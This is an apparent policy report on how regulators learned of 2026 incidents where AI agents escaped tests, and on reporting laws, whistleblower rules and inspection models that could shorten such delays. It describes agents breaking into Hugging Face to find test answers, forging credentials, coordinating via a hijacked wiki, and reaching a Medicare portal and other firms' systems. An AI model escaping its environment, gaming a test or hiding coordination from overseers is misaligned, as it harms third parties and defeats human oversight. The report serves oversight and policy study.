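These powers are a big change from the spring. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The Commission could now demand access to a model on the European market. In an urgent case, it could keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it had initial evidence of a breach.

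It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use the powers often. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of its staff work on AI safety. They also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, and hold the discussions with developers.

### The first requests

The AI Office probably first used its powers on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers, and the 24th was the Monday of the week in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had used the powers. She said this in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August, which rules out the date of 29 August given in the article on Mondaq. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following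 weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the letters concerned copyright and training data, so we can learn little about safety from that number. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them.

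According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions are mostly about procedures, so a company could answer them all truthfully without describing what its newest model can do.

Each request had to set a deadline, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published the deadlines. By 9 November, 77 days after the requests, the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

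Three days earlier, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests during the year. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that the earlier requests were already about such incidents. But Virkkunen says in ECO that the first requests were about general practices and that the questions about incidents came in November. If she is right, the specific questions came 74 days after the general ones. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow by about half in that time.

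Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. One reason she gave is that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A fine can't fix that, because a company can only answer a demand with what it has noticed or recorded.

### Does the Act cover an escape during a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Recital 97 gives him some support, because it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024).

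An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with the attack on Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell is probably right about a model that has never been on sale, because the recital makes no exception for tests that go wrong. His argument is weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold, since the exclusion covers only the time before a model reaches the market. The Commission may also be entitled to ask about an incident even if it was not a breach. A developer with other models on the European market has to keep them secure and watch for serious incidents, and how its agents got out of a test is good evidence of how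 well it does this.

The dispute will matter most if the Commission tries to impose a fine. Even if the Commission wins, its position would not cover a model that tried to escape and failed, because the attempt would have no effect on the EU market. The Commission would have to wait for an attempt that did affect it.

### What American officials can compel

| Tool | What it can obtain | What happens if the developer refuses |
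|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers and testimony | The FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance |
| FTC order for a special report | Written answers for a study of an industry | Daily penalties after a notice of default |
| Congressional letter | Whatever the developer chooses to give | Bad publicity |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit |

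The FTC mainly protects consumers, so a demand has to concern something like unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that called its agents reliable while hiding their break-ins would be an obvious target. The FTC would find it harder to justify a demand about a dangerous ability that the company had never mentioned to customers, though it could argue that exposing the public to that ability was unfair. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand and faces no penalty for resisting until a court orders it to comply.

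The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report, based on one unnamed source, that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. Neither the demands nor the answers seem to be public.

The FTC can order special reports without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, but the process is slow. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their partnerships with one another and gave them 45 days to answer. Its staff published their findings a year later.

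Any member of Congress can write to a company, and companies often answer to avoid looking evasive. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would let the government test its next major model before release. Within two weeks Sam Altman said the company was working on an agreement to do so, though the talks may have started before the letter.

A subpoena is stronger because committees can use it to require executives to testify under oath, and they don't have to accept a claim that the answer is a trade secret. If an executive refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A president who opposes regulating AI could therefore weaken the threat of prosecution. A lawsuit to enforce the subpoena doesn't depend on the Justice Department, but it can take years.

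At the start of December 2026, congressional subpoenas to AI developers were mostly still a promise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that their plans for January include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey joked that printing all the subpoenas would require new forests. It wasn't settled who would send them, because some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take work away from them. More than two dozen House members had also joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to look into the causes of incidents, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas.

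### What employees can report

Employees can tell officials things that nobody has thought to ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who supervises them or can fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

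If the company punishes such an employee, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or employees outside the safety team, such as a salesperson who overhears that a model has escaped. They also don't cover anyone who goes to a newspaper or to the EU's AI Office. California's general whistleblower law does protect employees outside the safety team, but mainly when they report lawbreaking, and a frightening test result may be legal.

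PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the AI Office's own online tool for insiders, who can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned about through work. It covers contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for example because of an imminent danger. But European law would do little to help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer found out and fired her, so the tool's anonymity probably protects most frontier researchers more than the directive does.

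Federal law gives no general protection to people who report AI dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. It doesn't appear to have passed. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

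The SEC is a partial substitute. It bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it about possible securities violations, and it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke that rule. The Washington Post obtained their letter, and the five senators wrote to Altman later that month.

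### When newspapers get there first

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Scheduled reports can easily miss a fact like this, because developers don't need to publish a transparency report for a model they never release.

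State officials could learn from the article that the model existed, roughly what was wrong with it and what OpenAI had decided to do, but not the test results or whether staff were still using the model internally. OpenAI may also have told some officials privately, so the article shows only that the public first learned this from the press.

Virkkunen's evidence is stronger because she was describing her own office. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This happened even though companies that had signed the EU code were already sending her office incident reports.

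Press reports are hard to rely on, though. An official can't question an anonymous source, and sources have their own motives, such as a grudge or a wish to influence a share price. Small errors also spread easily, as happened with the date of the EU's requests. A regulator should treat an article as a reason to ask for the documents.

### Suspicion and luck

American courts let an agency demand information with little evidence of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. In practice, the hard part is knowing what to ask. The Commission asked about escaped agents after hearing about several, and the FTC's reported demands also followed incidents that were already public.

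A regulator can get around this by making broader requests, such as for every occasion since January when an agent left its test environment. The Commission's question about the number of incidents is close to such a request. The Commission could have asked it in August, and would depend less on tips if it repeated the question every month.

Leaks can happen without an official thinking to ask, but they are more likely when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous result has a 1% chance of telling a reporter or a regulator within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 63% if 100 people know, and about 10% if ten do. News of a widely used internal model is therefore more likely to leak than an alarming result that only one small team has seen. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of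 its research, so in future fewer people may know enough to leak anything.

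## What did regulators learn in the 2026 incidents, and when?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI seems to have told the European Commission within about a day of realising that its agents were responsible. But by then the attack had been over for a week, and some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. News of several other incidents that came to light in 2026 took months to reach anyone in government.

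### Hugging Face, day by day

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and from its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI, around this date |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents probing OpenAI's research network | Security staff, who let the test continue |
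| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but nobody knew whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
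| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI informed the European Commission (date inferred) | EU officials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports | The public |

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, carried out some of it.

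It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI "knew". In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. In June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered a serious break-in on OpenAI's network, cleaned it up and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI writes that the people leading that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. It concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these early signs.

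OpenAI was quicker to report the software flaw the agents had used in June. It told the software's maker on 6 July, the day after it found the break-in. Security researchers have long had customs for reporting flaws to the companies that can fix them, but AI developers have no equivalent for misbehaving agents. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS.

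A police force was probably the first public authority to hear of the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when it announced it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But it couldn't tell the police whom to investigate. It knew an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

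OpenAI didn't know either. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask about the effects of the attack. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

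The public then got the story in stages. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release". On 28 July, it said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and gave its account of the warning signs in May and June in the full report on 26 August. An official who relied on public statements would have waited 15 days after the first announcement to learn that the agents had worked together, and 36 days to learn how much OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand. OpenAI may have told EU officials more in private.

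The outside investigation covered only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Readers can therefore compare two accounts of the attack, but they must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June.

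### Which authorities OpenAI told

The Commission hasn't said exactly when OpenAI notified it, but a spokesman confirmed on 23 July that a notification had arrived, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public. If the official was right, OpenAI must have sent the notice on 20 July, when it made the connection, or on 21 July, when it announced this. Otherwise, the notice arrived by 23 July at the latest.

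The AI Office could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI's notice arrived, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. OpenAI would have faced no immediate penalty if it had not reported, though it knew the powers were coming.

It is unknown whether OpenAI told California. OpenAI didn't mention a report to any regulator in its July announcement or updates, but it didn't mention the EU notice either, so the omission proves little. California keeps incident reports confidential, but a lawsuit could reveal whether OpenAI filed one. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

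It is also unknown whether OpenAI told any federal agency before its announcement. No federal law specifically required it to, according to CNA's September explainer. OpenAI later said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on its agents' behaviour, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. Those agencies could well include American ones.

### Did any law require a report?

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? | Deadline |
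|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part | 25 July |
| California SB 53 | Arguably, under the clause on deceptive models | 4 August, or 20 July on a stricter reading |
| New York RAISE Act | No, the law was not yet in force | It would have been 23 July, or 8 July on a stricter reading |
| SEC four-day rule | No, OpenAI is a private company | None |

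Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI had five days to send notice after learning on 20 July that its models were involved. It appears to have done so well before the deadline.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covered the attack, because the agents escaped from a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the rules cover this attack but warns that the law may not cover future attacks.

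The best argument that the incident was reportable is that one of the models was already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was available in Europe.

But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, only two days before the attack began. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also played the smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying private test data into a public dataset. Küsters would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had been testing only the research prototype. A model that its developer never plans to sell perhaps has the best claim to the exemption, even if it is more dangerous than the released model.

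Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under California's law are easy to rule out, because there is no sign that anyone died, that anyone was hurt or that the agents did damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and forged administrator credentials in the process. Forging credentials to fool a computer system could count as a deceptive technique, and the law's exclusion for tests of deception probably wouldn't apply to this hacking test.

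OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted test answers and weren't trying to fool its staff. Many of them wrote openly about the attack in their chain of thought, which OpenAI could read. The clause also requires that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could deny that it did, but this would be harder to argue after the company called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August.

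The reporting deadlines could arguably be counted from 5 July, because the clause doesn't require an outside victim and so might already have covered what OpenAI found on its own network that day. California's 15 days would then have ended on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face was over. If New York's law had been in force, its 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before the attack began.

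Under a faster deadline, OpenAI might have warned a regulator in time, but only on a broad reading of the law. OpenAI would have had to recognise a break-in on its own network as a sign of catastrophic risk before the leaders in charge understood what the agents were doing. The state would then have had three days to make sense of a short form and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests.

### What outsiders found

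From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German-language wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers discovered this and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to get around their own restrictions, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed the incident involving a hijacked German wiki. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. There was no theft or demonstrated measurable harm, so it isn't clear that any reporting deadline applied.

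News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. The Next Web and ABC Color took him to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier doesn't name the incident in the sentence ABC Color quotes, so he may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face. Either way, the Commission knew about the wiki by 7 September.

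On 11 September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A European Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

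Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. An official would probably need OpenAI's logs to check that account, since the company and the researchers disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

Google's case also dates from May. The company confirmed it in September, after a press report. It is unknown whether Google had already told a regulator.

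### What the companies found late

Anthropic found its incidents through a review that it began on 23 July, probably in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, in events going back to April. Anthropic informed the Commission before it went public, and presumably after it started the review, so EU officials must have heard between 23 and 30 July.

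If OpenAI's announcement did prompt Anthropic's review, the discovery depended partly on luck. Anthropic might have gone months without checking its own tests if OpenAI had missed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In the Australian case, the last step, informing the government, took longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents got access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, while it was already reviewing its agents' activity because of the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government learned of the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

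### How long each step took

Every delay in the table runs from the day the incident began. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Began | Time to notice | Time to tell a regulator | Time to tell the public | First word came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 days, and 9 to identify the victim | EU: 9 or 10 days (inferred). California and US federal bodies: unknown | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | The victim |
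| German-language wiki | 11 May | Unknown | EU: at most 119 days, though accounts of a formal report conflict | About 15 weeks | Outside researchers |
| RubyGems | May | Unknown | EU: no formal report by 18 September, 110 to 140 days later | 103 to 133 days | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April | 84 to 120 days | EU: 84 to 120 days (inferred) | 91 to 120 days | Anthropic |
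| Medicare portal | 18 June | 44 to 74 days | Australian government: 84 days | Unknown | OpenAI, apparently |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | 93 to 152 days | The press |

The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner than the other incidents, largely because the company, which has its own security team, noticed the intruders and published what it knew within days. The wiki was dormant, so nobody may have been around to notice thousands of new edits. How soon officials hear about an escaped agent seems to depend partly on whose computers it gets into.

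Developers told the EU quickly once they understood what had happened. In Anthropic's case, between 84 and 113 days passed before the review began, and at most seven more passed before the public knew. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only that last period, because in May and June Anthropic apparently didn't know that it had anything to report.

A deadline would have been more useful in Australia. The government heard about the access 10 to 40 days after OpenAI became aware of it. A duty to report within 72 hours, if it had covered the incident, would have saved 7 to 37 of the 84 days. It might also have helped with the wiki incident, which OpenAI's leaders knew about for weeks before they confirmed it.

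EU officials who received confidential notices also learned of the incidents only shortly before the public did, about a day earlier for Hugging Face and at most a week earlier for Anthropic. The notices may have contained more detail than the public announcements, but officials had little time to act on it before the incidents became public.

An incident can go unnoticed even when the evidence exists. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its chain of thought that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI's systems held this fairly plain description of the problem while it was happening, but nobody acted on it. Küsters points out that being able to detect bad behaviour in one agent's reasoning isn't the same as raising an alarm across millions of agents. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its product guardrails would have identified the attack as unsafe.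 If so, how long the attack took to notice depended partly on OpenAI's decision to run the test without those guardrails.

### How far six cases can be trusted

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. The EU's panel of independent scientists has warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. An agent that left no trace on anyone else's computers would be especially easy to miss, as would a dangerous ability that a model showed only in a private test. The true delays may therefore be longer than those in the table.

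The same problem makes it hard to say whether reporting is getting faster. The incidents from April and May took months to come out and the one from July took days, but other July incidents may not have surfaced yet. One with a delay of 150 days would not come to light until December. A fair comparison would have to wait until summer incidents have had as long to surface as those from the spring.

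Four of the six incidents involve OpenAI. Its agents may misbehave more often than other companies' agents, or researchers may have looked harder at OpenAI after July. OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's review, so the cases aren't independent, and several of the discoveries may have happened because one victim was alert.

Many of the dates also come from the companies. OpenAI decided which early signs to describe, and only it can say when its leaders first heard about the wiki. A developer that wants to look quick has a reason to count from the day its leaders understood an incident. Counting from the day an employee first saw something odd would add 55 days to OpenAI's own record on Hugging Face.

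## What reporting arrangements would shorten the delay?

Shorter filing deadlines would have done little to speed up the reporting of most of the 2026 incidents, because developers took weeks or months to notice them or to understand what they had seen. Several proposals address that earlier delay. Some would require companies to report warning signs before anyone gets hurt, and others would place an outsider where they could see them directly.

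### Dangerous abilities and near misses

If testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, no current law treats the discovery as an incident. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the developer to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that the model had the ability. The bill also covers abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, and unprompted evidence that a model can speed up AI research enough to affect national security or public safety.

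Such a duty mainly cuts the time a company spends deciding whether to report. It would have made no difference for Astra, because the report would have been due on 13 August, six days after OpenAI's public announcement. The duty would matter more for a developer that preferred not to announce such a result.

The bill doesn't require tests, so it would do nothing about an ability that nobody has tested for, and it might even give a company a reason not to look. Once one model has a reportable ability, such as skill at hacking, nearly every later model will have it too, and officials could receive a stream of similar reports. One remedy, which Charnock and colleagues take from work by Delaney and others, is to make the depth of a report depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one.

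Moran's bill also covers misbehaviour, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or get into systems without permission, but it exempts some tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission around 26 May. If the bill had been in force and covered the model, a report could have been due on 2 June, 39 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But only one team seems to have known about the incident, and the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Requiring staff to report such events to one named person within a day might save more time than shortening the company's deadline.

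Near misses also count when only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. For example, a model might give a would-be poisoner good instructions that he lacks the skill to follow.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to the state laws but fills their largest gap. It copies most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the condition that stolen weights or a loss of control must lead to death or injury. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, even if nobody had been hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four reporting triggers require no harm and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days to report.

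The virus discovery would still not count as an incident under this bill. Officials might read about it in the next quarterly summary of internal risks.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above capability or other thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Triggers that need no harm | Dangerous abilities, attempts to escape control, theft of weights or a credible attempt, near misses | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, some deception of the developer |
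| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce, who must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Regular reports | None | Quarterly summaries of internal risks and yearly audits for large developers |
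| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. This would cover some start-ups that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but not those without any revenue.

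Neither bill is close to becoming law. The AI Incident Reporting Act has one sponsor and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible.

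According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it by 1 December and might go ahead without him. Her version would widen incident reporting and require companies to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and have that use audited. Bills that haven't passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats will control the next Congress, so Trahan's version is probably a better guide to what comes next than the text in the table.

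### What a report on internal models should contain

Like the laws in California and New York, the FRONTIER Act specifies very little about what its quarterly summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what such reports should cover. They want developers to report on every model that does privileged work inside the company, every 90 days or sooner if the developer's internal use changes significantly. An asterisk marks the four items they would require first.

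| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few public tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that goes to running them; large differences in ability from public models, for example in hacking* |
| Use | The kinds of task; how long the models run without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how* |
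| Safeguards | The protections in place*; how the company has tried to defeat them; results on tests of misalignment and of how easy the models are to monitor |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned response*; how often it reviews its practices; who has access |

An official who received answers to the four priority items would know whether an AI system much more capable than the public models was running, and who was checking its work.

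The list oddly omits the date each model came into use. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave the question a lower priority. For a regulator trying to stay current, the start date may be the most useful fact in the report, and the developer could provide it with almost no effort.

The 90-day schedule also means that an official learns of each change 45 days late on average, if changes come at random times. At its recent pace, the time horizon METR measures grows by about 30% in that time. Reporting significant changes early would help, but the developer decides what is significant. A short notice within a week of any new model starting privileged work would leave less to judgement, although companies would still argue about when a model they train continuously becomes a new one.

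Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify these reports. They point to two encouraging examples, both of which relied on companies giving access voluntarily. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has also assessed the risk from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable ones.

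### Who should get which details

A company will report sooner if it doesn't have to tell everyone everything. Kolt and colleagues would keep training details from rival developers. In their cybersecurity example, only officials would get the list of known flaws in the software used for training, but independent experts and rival developers would also get the results of attempted break-ins. The experts could then help officials understand a report, which would shorten the last part of the delay.

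Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers in voluntary schemes pay a deposit, which they would get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The public would get a summary, which can be useful even if it reveals little about methods. For example, a developer that says "We have a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software" warns security teams without helping anyone build such a model.

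In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, and that requiring reports doesn't give anyone the staff to respond.

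The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, 58 days after OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet. With an early warning from OpenAI, it might have started in May, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI gave one.

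The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing. But so far its members have shared only with one another, so a company's rivals could hear of a near miss while officials heard nothing. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would partly fix that by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect voluntary reports of AI failures in a national database. For the most serious near misses, Moran's approach of requiring a report but limiting its use against the company seems better, because companies can ignore a voluntary database.

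### Chips before models

Reports on hardware would give the earliest warning. Barnett wants mandatory reports of AI capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and wants governments to track where chips are. Like the contracts in Anthropic's S-1, chip reports would arrive before a model exists but couldn't show what the chips are for. Officials would learn much more if developers also had to declare large training runs in advance, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

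Barnett mentions two further options: inspectors based permanently at the company and regular interviews with researchers. Interviews are cheap and underrated. An official who had asked OpenAI's training teams in June whether anything had surprised them that month might have heard about the agents on the internet.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Barnett's model for permanent inspectors is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began stationing inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Traditionally, at least two inspectors work at each site. They visit the control room, walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, and read the operator's own records of problems. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the operator's staff from announcing that an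 inspector has arrived.

Even with inspectors, operators must notify the NRC of specified events, usually within one, four or eight hours. The inspector can then go and look, and regional offices send specialists for harder questions. The NRC publishes most of the inspection findings.

On-site inspectors can miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that, over several years, leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

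### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long based teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can't check every loan, so they plan the year around the bank's main risks, read internal reports and meet managers and auditors. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank's management and board what to fix. These findings are normally confidential, though formal enforcement orders are usually public.

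A regulator with on-site examiners can still be slow to act on a problem, as the OCC was at Wells Fargo. In January 2010, the OCC's lead examiner asked a senior manager about 700 internal complaints concerning sales incentives. The OCC's later review found that its staff had not followed up properly. The OCC fined the bank over unauthorized accounts in September 2016, more than six years after that conversation.

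### What would carry over to AI

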